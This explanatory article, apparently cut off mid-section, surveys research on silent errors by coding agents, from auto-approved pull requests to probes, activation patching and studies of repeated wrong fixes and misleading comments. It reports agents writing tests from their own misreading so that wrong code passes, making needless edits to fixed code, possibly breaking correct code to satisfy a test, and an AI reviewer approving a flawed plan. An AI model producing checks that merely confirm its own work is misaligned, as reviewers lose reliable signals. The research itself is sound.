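# Predicting Silent Errors by Coding Agents from Inside the Model

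## What a silent error is and how one can look for it

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps to finish a software task. Agents sometimes make silent errors, which are defects in code that runs, looks plausible and passes whatever checks the project has. Software engineers have long looked for defects by running a program or examining its text. More recently, researchers have begun to examine the numbers the model computes internally as it produces each piece of code, to see whether they can be used to predict a mistake.

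### From task to merge

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical workflow for a coding agent. A developer gives the agent a task, such as a bug report. The agent explores the repository (the project's files and their history), may draw up a plan, and edits the code on a branch, a parallel version that leaves the main code unchanged. It works in a temporary environment where it can run the project's tests and linters, which are programs that flag suspicious or badly formed code. It then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. Reviewers comment on it, and someone merges or rejects it.

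A defect usually enters early, when the model misreads the task or the surrounding code, and each later step can miss it. The agent may run tests that never run the faulty line, or write new tests based on the same misreading. A reviewer may then skim the change and overlook the defect.

Two steps on this route used to require a person. When Copilot opens a pull request, the project's automated workflows wait for a human to approve them, but GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes the wait. Six months later, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI review can count as the approval a repository requires before a merge. The feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. Where they turn it on, a change can satisfy the approval rule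 without a human reading it.

Other organisations sort changes by risk. Meta's RADAR system lands low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a language model's review. PyTorch, the machine-learning library, now has a related open-source system that can approve its maintainers' pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The main pressure is the volume of changes. Udmalpet, Xia and colleagues (2026), who built RADAR, report that changes per developer at Meta rose 51%, mostly because of agents, while the share that got timely review fell. The web company Vercel uses a classifier that reads the changed lines and defaults to "low risk" if it finds no evidence of danger. It rates 93% of changes that affect data integrity as high risk, according to Vercel's *58 percent of prs in our largest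 monorepo merge without human review*. But a rating like this mostly reflects what sort of code a change touches, so a wrong number in a small helper function could easily pass as low risk.

Review records don't fully show how often people read agents' changes, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without commenting. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 20,621 of 33,596 agent pull requests (61.4%), and only AI reviewers on another 7,625. But its counts show at least one human reviewer on about 30% of agent pull requests and 31% of human ones in the repositories where the two could be compared. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a wider gap, with no review comments on 50.2% of agent pull requests and 37.9% of human ones.

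### A wrong loop that passes its test

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd values at even positions. Python counts positions from zero, so the even positions hold the first item, the third, the fifth and so on. A language model produced a program whose core amounts to this:

```python
total = 0
for i in range(1, len(values), 2):   # should start at 0
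    if values[i] % 2 != 0:
        total += values[i]
```

The loop starts at position 1, so it visits the odd positions. The right answer for [5, 8, 7, 1] is 12, the sum of 5 and 7, but the program reads 8 and 1, drops the 8 because it is even, and returns 1. For [3, 3], a correct program adds the first 3 and this one adds the second, so both return 3. Both also return 0 for any list of even numbers. The wrong program would therefore pass a test suite that contains only [3, 3] and [2, 4, 6].

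A tester needs an oracle to know that 12 is right. An oracle is whatever decides if a program's output is correct. In this example it is an expected value worked out by hand, but it can also be a trusted reference program or a property that every correct answer must have. If an agent writes its own test from the same misreading, it will use 1 as the expected value, and the test will pass.

The example comes from *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro and Devanbu, 2025), which reports that the open-weight model CodeLlama 7B gives the wrong program a higher probability than a correct one.

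### Three meanings of "silent"

Researchers use the word for three different situations, which makes their failure rates easy to misread.

In the weakest sense, an error is silent if you can't detect it by watching whether the agent finished. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a run that doesn't crash and submits a well-formed patch (a set of edits) that is wrong. Running the project's tests exposes these errors at once, but Mehta argues that they still matter because companies using agents rarely have a trustworthy test for each new fix, so their operators watch completion signals. Those signals can be badly misleading. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of Mehta's runs but fixed the bug in 44% of them, and it often repeated the same wrong fix. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) shows a similar pattern for an agent built on open-weight models. Of its 126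 unresolved tasks, 115 had a patch that applied cleanly but did not fix the bug.

In a stricter sense, a silent error is one that the available tests miss. Researchers study these errors by checking the agent's change with hidden tests, which the agent never saw. In *FeatureArc* (2026), recent agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, build a feature over several stages and tend to stop when their own tests pass. In 161 groups of attempts at the same stage, some attempts ended with the agent's own tests passing and others with them failing. The hidden tests passed in 52.9% of the attempts that passed the agent's tests and 47.9% of those that failed them, a difference of about five percentage points. Passing self-tests were less reliable after a failed stage, when 75.5% of the stages that passed them failed the hidden tests, compared with 28.7% after a sound stage.

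Security flaws are a special case because ordinary tests seldom simulate attacks. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, 2026) ran seven agent frameworks on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old and weak model. Out of 1,030 runs, they confirmed by hand 170 patches that parsed, passed the available functional checks and were still vulnerable. In one, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from outside input. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The patch passed because the tests used only harmless inputs. The count can't be used to estimate how common such patches are, because the researchers chose tasks to turn up varied failures.

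In the strictest sense, a silent error must also get past reviewers. Bai and colleagues describe a case in which one AI role planned a file-reading feature without restricting which paths a user could request, a second role implemented the plan, and an AI reviewer checked that the feature was complete and approved it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests stronger reviewers on real bugs from open-source projects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. In its first five comments, the best AI reviewer, running Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that came to light only afterwards. So bugs that people miss in review are harder for the model too, though it still finds most of them. The changes go back to 2015, and many of the bugs are presumably the work of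 human programmers. The test also covers only bugs that somebody eventually noticed, because nobody has a sample of the ones that remain unnoticed.

Whether an error is silent therefore depends on the checks around the code, even when the code stays the same. If the test suite includes [5, 8, 7, 1], the tests catch the error in the odd-position loop, and it is silent only to a completion monitor. If the suite has only [3, 3], the tests miss the error too. If a reviewer then reads `range(1, ...)` and approves it, the error is silent in the strictest sense.

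### Looking inside the model

Tests, fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs), static analysis (examining code without running it) and review are external checks, which need only the code or its behavior. An internal check examines the model's computation.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state or residual stream. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), each list has 3,584 numbers. The list as a whole carries information about the text so far, though a single number may not mean anything to a human reader. Reading the list requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers work with open-weight models.

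A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one property from hidden states, such as "this code is wrong". Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, describe one of the plainest recipes. Average the hidden states for many correct programs, average them for many incorrect ones, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}$$

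The result is a direction, and a new program scores higher the further its hidden state points along it. A probe that works shows that the hidden states contain information that helps separate the correct programs from the wrong ones, but not that the model uses this information when it writes code. The information may also not be about correctness. In the running example, the benchmark's correct solution is a one-line expression and the wrong program is a loop, so a probe trained on many such pairs might learn to recognise loops.

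Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects what a model does. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the hidden state at one layer and one token from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. One prompt might ask for even positions and the other for odd ones. If the copied state makes the model start its loop at the other index, that state influences the choice. If nothing changes, the choice may depend on a different state or on several states together.

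Hidden states mix many things together in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull them apart. It rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a longer list of features $f$, most of them zero at any moment, and then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ of the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = fW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

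ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the network learns the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ in training. *Interpretability without actionability* turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. Training penalises active features, so only a few are active at once and a researcher can study them one by one. The researcher still has to interpret what each feature stands for.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model is writing: $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A researcher can also hold a sparse autoencoder feature at a fixed value. A predictable change in the output is evidence that the direction affects behavior. These methods can fail even when the relevant information can be read from the hidden states. *Interpretability without actionability* reports that such methods could not correct a language model's errors despite near-perfect internal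 representations.

### Scoring a check

Any check that flags code as suspect, internal or external, makes two kinds of mistake. Imagine 1,000 changes, of which 50 are defective, and a check with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of defective changes that the check flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged changes that are defective, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and comes to 0.43. Accuracy is a poor guide, because a check that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

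Many checks give a program a score instead of a yes or no, with a higher score meaning more suspicious. AUC measures how well these scores rank programs, as the chance that a random wrong program scores higher than a random right one. If two wrong programs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the wrong program scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

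The base rate is the share of all changes that are defective before any check, 5% in the table. Precision depends heavily on it. If the same check is run on 500 defective and 500 sound changes, it flags 400 of the defective ones and 50 of the sound ones. Recall is still 80% and AUC is unchanged, but precision rises from 30% to 89%. Experiments with probes often pair each wrong program with a right one, which makes the base rate 50%, so their results can look much better than what a reviewer would see.

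Real base rates are probably far lower, although nobody can count defects that remain undiscovered. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days and confirmed a later fix to the same change for 4.5% of them. Within the same repositories, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) instead traced bugs back to the commits that caused them and found that human pull requests were slightly more likely to contain one, though the difference was significant in only one of the periods studied. It is therefore unsettled whether agents or humans introduce more bugs. The order of magnitude matters more for judging a check, because at a few defects per hundred changes, even a good check raises mostly false alarms.

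### What would count as anticipating an error

A heuristic is a rule of thumb inside a model that often gives the right answer and fails on a predictable class of inputs. If researchers could find the heuristics behind silent errors, they could warn of a mistake before anyone had run the code. An internal finding anticipates errors in this sense if it does four things:

1. It names a heuristic.
2. It shows that the heuristic causes wrong code.
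3. It says in advance which inputs trigger it.
4. It adds something that external checks miss.

"Inputs" here means what the model reads, the task and the surrounding code, and not the lists that the finished function receives.

At least two habits could produce the odd-position loop. The model might count positions from one, as people ordinarily do, which would make the loop correct under that convention. Or the word "odd" in "odd values" might influence which positions it chooses. A probe that flags the program as wrong cannot tell these habits apart, but changing the task could. If the prompt requests the *even* values at even positions, a model that counts from one will still start its loop at 1, whereas a model misled by the word "odd" should now start at 0, which is correct. A researcher who had found one of these habits inside the model could predict which tasks will go wrong before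 the model generates any code, and could use patching or steering to check that removing the habit removes the error.

The fourth condition is as much about the time and access a check requires as about insight. One test on [5, 8, 7, 1] catches this bug in a fraction of a second, without access to the model's weights. An internal warning about the same function is useful only where nobody has thought to write that test.

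## Agents that submit the same wrong fix every time

There is little point in searching a model for a habit behind an agent's mistakes if those mistakes are random. A simple way to check is to give the agent the same task several times. Mehta did this with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. For each task, the agent gets the issue text and the repository as it was before the fix. Its patch counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the project's own fix.

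Each model attempted each task five times, starting each run from a fresh copy of the repository and sampling with enough randomness for the runs to differ. Mehta counts a task as a silent failure for a model if all five runs submit a patch and none of the patches passes.

| Model | Runs that submitted | Runs that resolved the issue | Silent-failure tasks (of 50) | Share of failed runs from those tasks |
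|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

To get the last column for GPT-5, start with its 250 runs, of which 111 resolved the issue and 139 failed. The 19 silent-failure tasks account for 19 × 5 = 95 of those failures:

$$\frac{19 \times 5}{139} \approx 68\%$$

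Gemini's low figure partly reflects how often it ended a run without a fix. In all five runs of one matplotlib task, it repeated the same search commands until it hit the 250-step limit and never edited a file. Such runs are expensive, but an operator can see that they failed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so these rates don't describe current agents.

On most tasks, a model either succeeded in all five runs or failed in all five. If GPT-5 had the same 44% chance of success on every task, it would fail all five runs on about 3 of the 50 tasks, but it did so on 19. So failure depends heavily on the task, but that could mean only that some tasks are too hard for the model. Mehta makes the stronger claim that the agent arrives at the same wrong fix each time.

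### How alike the wrong patches are

There is limited evidence that agents submit the same wrong fix every time. On GPT-5's silent-failure tasks, the five patches for each task had an average text similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from unrelated tasks. Two other measures show the same pattern. But 0.27 is far from identical, and unrelated tasks are a weak baseline because two attempts at the same bug will usually edit the same function, whether they are right or wrong.

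It is fairer to compare these patches with all of the same model's repeated attempts, including the successful ones. Mehta reports average similarities for those of 0.29 for GPT-5, 0.42 for Gemini and 0.31 for Llama 4. If both sets of figures use the same text measure, the silent-failure patches are slightly less alike than average for all three models (0.27, 0.39 and 0.26). Only Claude's are more alike, at 0.18 against 0.13. The agents may still be repeating a misreading, because a correct reading also produces similar patches, but the similarity scores don't show that they are.

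Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. Eight of the 50 tasks went unsolved in every run by every model, and 7 tasks were silent failures for at least three models. Mehta calls these shared tasks "interpretation traps", where the obvious reading of the issue leads away from the real fix. Llama 4 failed silently on 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent-failure tasks, but it failed silently on 33 of the 50 tasks overall, so chance alone would produce an overlap of 12 or 13. Another 16 tasks were silent failures for only one model.

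Results from other agents fit the idea of an early wrong turn. *CausalDS* (2026) ran data-science agents three times on each task. If a data-science error occurred in any of the runs, it occurred in all three 51.9% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a reasoning error and 8.3% for a tool or runtime error. Errors of judgment therefore seem to recur much more often than tool or runtime errors. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents built on seven frontier models and found that the decisive error came at a median of step 7.

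### A misreading that the issue invited

Mehta's main example is a task from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. When a user adds a certain kind of array to a table, astropy silently converts it to a special type. The reference fix deletes the code that does this, but Claude kept the conversion and added a `FutureWarning`, a message telling users that the behavior will change. GPT-5 did the same in only 7 steps. All ten runs submitted a patch that failed.

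The developer who opened the issue had suggested holding off on the change that might break existing code, so the agents' caution may not be the shared habit it looks like. According to the copy in Lightrun's *Consider removing auto-transform of structured column into NdarrayMixin*, the developer proposed adding a `FutureWarning` now and removing the code in version 5.2. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which had GPT-5 label the information in issues like this one, lists both steps too. The agents carried out the first step, but the hidden tests checked for the second. In the comments, the maintainers discussed leaving the change out of version 5.1, which may be why the final fix skipped the warning. The issue text doesn't mention that, so it seems harsh to say the agents misread it.

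The hidden tests can also be at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name will fail every time.

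That percentage is about 82 tasks. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) found that seven more recent models, with one attempt each, all failed on 64 of the 500 tasks. The flawed tasks may not be the same as the unsolved ones, but there are enough of them to account for a large part of the unsolved set.

Training data also makes the results harder to interpret. With some prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced the lines that the astropy fix deletes. A model that has memorized the fix could pass where the issue text alone would mislead it, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

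Mehta also tried to fix the failures with two prompts, in 750 more runs. The first required the agent to state its understanding of the bug and its strategy before editing anything. Claude's resolve rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. The second, which Mehta tried only on GPT-5, required the agent to write a failing test first, and the resolve rate went from 44.4% to 44.0%. GPT-5's silent-failure tasks fell from 19 to 16 with the second prompt, but six runs now submitted nothing, and a single missing patch removes a task from the count.

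Mehta concludes that simple prompts can't fix errors of interpretation. But these prompts would also fail if the issue were ambiguous, because asking an agent to explain its reading or write a test doesn't tell it which reading the hidden tests require.

### Editing code that is already fixed

In another experiment, Mehta applied the reference fix for ten tasks before the agent started, then gave the agent the original bug report. The agent didn't have to guess the right fix, because the correct response was to change nothing. Each model edited the code in 60–90% of its 50 runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs.

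Ten tasks is very few, but *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) reports a larger version with 200 tasks and five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Even not counting edits to tests and documentation, the models made needless changes in 35–65% of cases. More thinking made little difference. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time at its lowest effort setting and 65.8% at its highest.

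The wording of the prompt mattered far more:

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then address it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or abstain | 80.5% | 88.5% |

So the agents could often tell that the bug was gone, but many still edited the code unless the prompt presented making no change as acceptable. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect the cause is training, which consists mostly of tasks that require a change.

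The best prompt also made the agents more likely to leave an incorrect fix in place. In 150 further cases, the researchers applied an incorrect fix beforehand, so the code still needed work. Even with the bug report alone, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases, and the prompt that allowed abstaining raised this to 81.3%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3% to 93.6%. The agents seem to have been reacting partly to signs that somebody had already dealt with the bug, rather than checking whether the code worked.

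This is better evidence of a habit than the repeated patches, because the right answer doesn't depend on a disputed reading of the issue. It also lets us predict which inputs will trigger the error, namely reports of bugs that someone has already fixed. The researchers found this by observing behavior, without looking inside any model.

### Old bugs, written again

A model might also repeat a mistake because it learned the mistake from its training data. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 historical bugs from open-source Java projects, gave seven models the code before each buggy line, and had them write the next line. In one case, a function compares two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and needs an iterator for each. The original programmer mistakenly used `p1` for both, and GPT-3.5 did the same.

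The main reported result is that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but the counts for the seven models add up to 415 of 1,043, or 40%. The researchers didn't run any code. They counted a line as buggy if its text was closer to the old bug than to the fix, so some of the other 628 "bugs" may be harmless. The share of identical bugs ranged from 15% for Gemma 7B to 83% for GPT-4o. All seven models, which also include GPT-4 and CodeLlama 13B, are now old. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers tested separately, the share was 37%.

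Memorisation probably explains much of GPT-4o's result. Its identical share falls to 117 of 567 (21%) on a second set of bugs, which date from October 2021 to September 2023 and are less likely to be in the training data.

*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly, using 16,899 one-statement Java bugs and three families of small open-weight models: StarCoder2, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3. Much of the models' training code is public, so the researchers could search it for the buggy and fixed versions of each line. All the models wrote the old bug much more often than the fix, most of all when only the bug was in the training data. But they also wrote the bug much more often for the 67% of pairs where the search found neither version, so recitation alone can't explain the result.

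The way the bugs were collected may explain part of this. Every case comes from a place where a programmer wrote the wrong line, so the preceding code presumably makes the mistake look natural. The probabilities that the models assigned to the buggy and fixed lines are also hard to interpret. For the unseen pairs, the fix won 76–79% of the time when comparing only the least likely token in each line, but 56–58% of the time on perplexity, which takes every token into account. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the models in some sense "know" the fix is more probable, but that seems too strong when the two measures differ this much.

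### From repetition to a cause inside the model

When five runs fail in the same way, the cause is probably something that stayed the same across them. That could be a tendency in the model's weights, but it could also be the issue text, the repository or the hidden tests. Mehta's experiment can't separate these possibilities.

Tasks with clearer instructions help to rule out ambiguity. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 contest-style problems with precise specifications and a single correct behavior. Twelve models, among them GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote several programs for each. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests independently, they should share on average

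$$E_{ij} = \frac{F_i F_j}{T}$$

failures. Two programs that each fail 2 of 10 tests should share 0.4. The actual overlap averaged about two standard deviations above this baseline, and 3.4 on edge cases such as the largest allowed input.

Some of that is again due to difficulty, because the formula treats all tests as equally hard. But failures overlapped more among programs from the same model than among programs from different models, although all the programs faced the same tests. Changing the prompt, even to ask for an unconventional solution, made almost no difference. This is the best evidence here that part of the repetition comes from the model. Running a model several times and taking a majority vote is therefore a weak defence. Five programs from the same model achieved only 24% of the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

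Shi and Assunção analysed repeated runs of two older Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 522 issues. The difficulty of the issue accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for 42%. Only 4.6% came from particular models being better or worse at particular issues. A habit that many models share would show up as difficulty in this analysis, so the 4.6% figure doesn't rule out shared habits. But many failures are due to chance, and a search for stable causes will not explain those.

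Task difficulty can also make a warning look better than it is. On a different set of runs, by seven more recent models, Shi and Assunção scored each task by how many *other* models had failed it. This score reached an AUC of 0.92 without using anything from the run itself. A probe that had learned only to recognise hard tasks could therefore also reach a high AUC, yet give no information about why a particular patch is wrong.

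The astropy task allows a more direct test. Researchers could delete the sentence that proposes a `FutureWarning`, leave the rest of the issue unchanged, and run the agents again. If the agents now remove the conversion, the issue text caused the wrong fix. If they keep adding warnings, a cautious habit is the more likely explanation, and researchers could look for it by changing the model's hidden states, as others have done for simpler heuristics. Of Mehta's four models, only Llama 4 Maverick has public weights, so outside researchers could not do this with GPT-5.

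## Heuristics traced inside models: arithmetic and misleading names

Arithmetic is one of the easiest places to look for heuristics inside a model, because every question has one right answer and researchers can generate as many questions as they need. In 2024, researchers found that several models subtract by combining many rough rules, each of which narrows down the answer a little, rather than by using the method people learn at school. Later experiments found similar rules in models that compare lengths, and tested how models read code whose names or comments are misleading.

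### Subtraction by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open-weight models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Their main results come from Llama 3 8B, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's output with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They then did the same for single neurons. A neuron here is one number that the model computes at one layer. When that number is large, it adds a fixed pattern to the hidden state, which can raise the scores of particular answers. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the second half of the model were enough to get the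 answers right.

The researchers then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. An automatic procedure sorted 91% of the important neurons into rule types like these.

No single rule gives the answer, but several together can. Suppose a model had only three rules, and each added one point to every answer that fits it:

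| Rule | 155 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Result is between 140 and 165 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The right answer, 158, wins by one point. If the third rule failed to respond to this prompt, 158 and 168 would tie.

To check that the rules cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on prompts that fit the rule, and by less on prompts that didn't. The model therefore uses these rules, but it can often answer correctly without any one of them.

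The researchers also compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong answers had more applicable neurons on average, contrary to the researchers' suspicion that too few rules applied to the harder prompts. However, the neurons' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker when the model was wrong. Measuring this support helps explain errors afterwards, but it can't serve as a warning because it requires knowing the correct answer.

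### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

A more recent experiment comes closer to predicting errors. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A sound method converts both lengths to the same unit. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the numbers and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the units in metres, the first length is larger when this margin is positive:

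$$\log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, using base-10 logarithms, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

The models seem to rely instead on two cruder cues: which number is larger and which unit is larger. These cues usually give the right answer when the lengths are far apart. When the lengths are nearly equal but the units differ, the cues conflict, and accuracy drops sharply.

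Sasaki and colleagues tested this by fitting simple formulas to Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences when it compared metric lengths. For close comparisons, the directions of the two cues explained 76% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one answer, while the true margin explained 2%. The researchers then replaced the parts of the hidden state that carried the number and unit differences with the same parts from other questions. The answers shifted as the cues predicted, more reliably than when the researchers replaced the parts that matched other explanations.

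So a person who knows about these cues can, without running the model, pick out questions that will be hard for it. This is the third of the four conditions for anticipating an error. But the questions are not about code, and the models Sasaki and colleagues tested answered immediately, without reasoning at length first.

### A comment that contradicts the code

Code also gives a model two sources of information that can disagree, namely what the code does and what its names and comments suggest it does. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions each. In simplified form, one of them looks like this:

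```python
# Check whether n is even
def compute(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

The expression `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing by 2, so the function returns True for even numbers. The other two versions change either the comment or the code:

| Version | Comment | Code | Comment suggests for 4 | Code returns for 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | even | `== 0` | True | True |
| Comment changed | odd | `== 0` | False | True |
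| Code changed | even | `== 1` | True | False |

In other functions, the misleading cue is a name. The researchers asked four open-weight models to predict each function's output, and counted an answer as correct if it matched what the code returns.

| Model | Aligned | Comment or name changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9% | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
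| Mistral 7B | 73.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8% | 35.6% | 33.3% |

The average fall was 39.7 percentage points. Many of the wrong answers matched what the comment or name suggested, and for some models such answers made up nearly half of all answers.

The size of the fall is partly due to how the researchers chose the functions. They kept a pair of versions only if at least one of the four models got the aligned version right and followed the misleading cue in the other. This guarantees that at least a quarter of the model-and-function combinations go from right to wrong, which could account for 25 of the 39.7 points. The results show that the heuristic exists in all four models, but not how often it causes errors in ordinary code.

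### Patching one function step by step

The researchers then looked for the hidden states that carry the misleading cue. For the function above, they used Qwen2.5 7B with the aligned version and the version whose comment says "odd". The code returns True in both. The procedure works like this:

1. Run the model on the "odd" version and save the hidden state at every layer and token.
2. Run it on the "even" version and record how much higher it scores True than False.
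3. Run the "even" version again, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and one token with the saved state from the "odd" run.
4. Let the model finish, and measure how far its preference has moved toward that of the "odd" run.
5. Repeat for every layer and every token from the changed word onward.

The two versions must split into the same number of tokens so that their saved states line up, which is why the versions differ by only one or two small changes.

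A recovery score expresses the result of each patch. If $m$ is the model's preference for True over False, then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{even}}}{m_{\text{odd}} - m_{\text{even}}}$$

Suppose True leads by 3 in the "even" run and trails by 1 in the "odd" run. If a patch reduces the lead from 3 to 1, the recovery is (1 − 3) / (−1 − 3) = 0.5, so the one patched state accounts for about half of the effect. A score of 1 means the patch reproduces the whole effect.

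In this example, patching had a strong effect in three places. The first was the word "odd" in an early layer, the second was the `0` in the code, and the third was the last token before the answer, in the final layers. Abdelsalam and colleagues found the same pattern across 720 sets of patches, which covered all the functions and models and both directions of copying:

| Where the patch was | Layer with the strongest effect | Median recovery |
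|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between | 10–11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23–26 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers and the other models have 32.

High scores in the first and last rows are almost inevitable, so they are less impressive than they look. In the earliest layers, the two runs differ almost only at the changed word, so copying its hidden state is much like editing the word itself. In the final layers, the model computes its answer from the last token, so copying that token's hidden state is much like copying the answer.

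The middle row contains the main finding. The effect was concentrated in a few tokens after the comment, with a median of one per run, rather than spread across all of them. In the example, that token is the `0` in the test for evenness. By the middle layers, the hidden state at a piece of code carries information about a comment that contradicts that code. The experiment doesn't show which components put the information there, or whether removing it would prevent the error.

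### Tests that follow the comment

Abdelsalam and colleagues also asked the models to write three test assertions for each function. An assertion states an expected value, such as `assert compute(4) == True`. When the comments and names matched the code, 78–90% of the assertions passed. The pass rate fell by 19–32 points when the researchers changed the comment or name, and by 30–44 points when they changed the code.

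Again, the errors followed a pattern. Between 18% and 42% of the assertions expected the value that the misleading cue suggested. For the version whose comment says "odd", such an assertion would be `assert compute(4) == False`, even though the code returns True.

Patching showed that the misleading information moved into the test as the model wrote it. The researchers gave the model its own assertion up to the `==` and patched its internal states before it filled in the expected value. The information appeared first at the changed word, then at a few tokens of the function, then at a few tokens of the half-written assertion, and finally just before the expected value.

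Some of these tests may not be mistakes. The experiment treats the code as correct, but in a real project the comment might be right and the code wrong. A test that follows the comment would then fail and expose the bug. If the comment is out of date, the test will fail on correct code, and an agent that trusts its own test may break the code to make the test pass. In both cases, though, someone can at least notice the failing test.

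Other tests are more likely to leave an error silent because they pass even though the comment and the code disagree. Up to 15% of the assertions used inputs for which both readings give the same value, such as the list [3, 3] for the odd-position loop.

### Breaking a correct answer and restoring it

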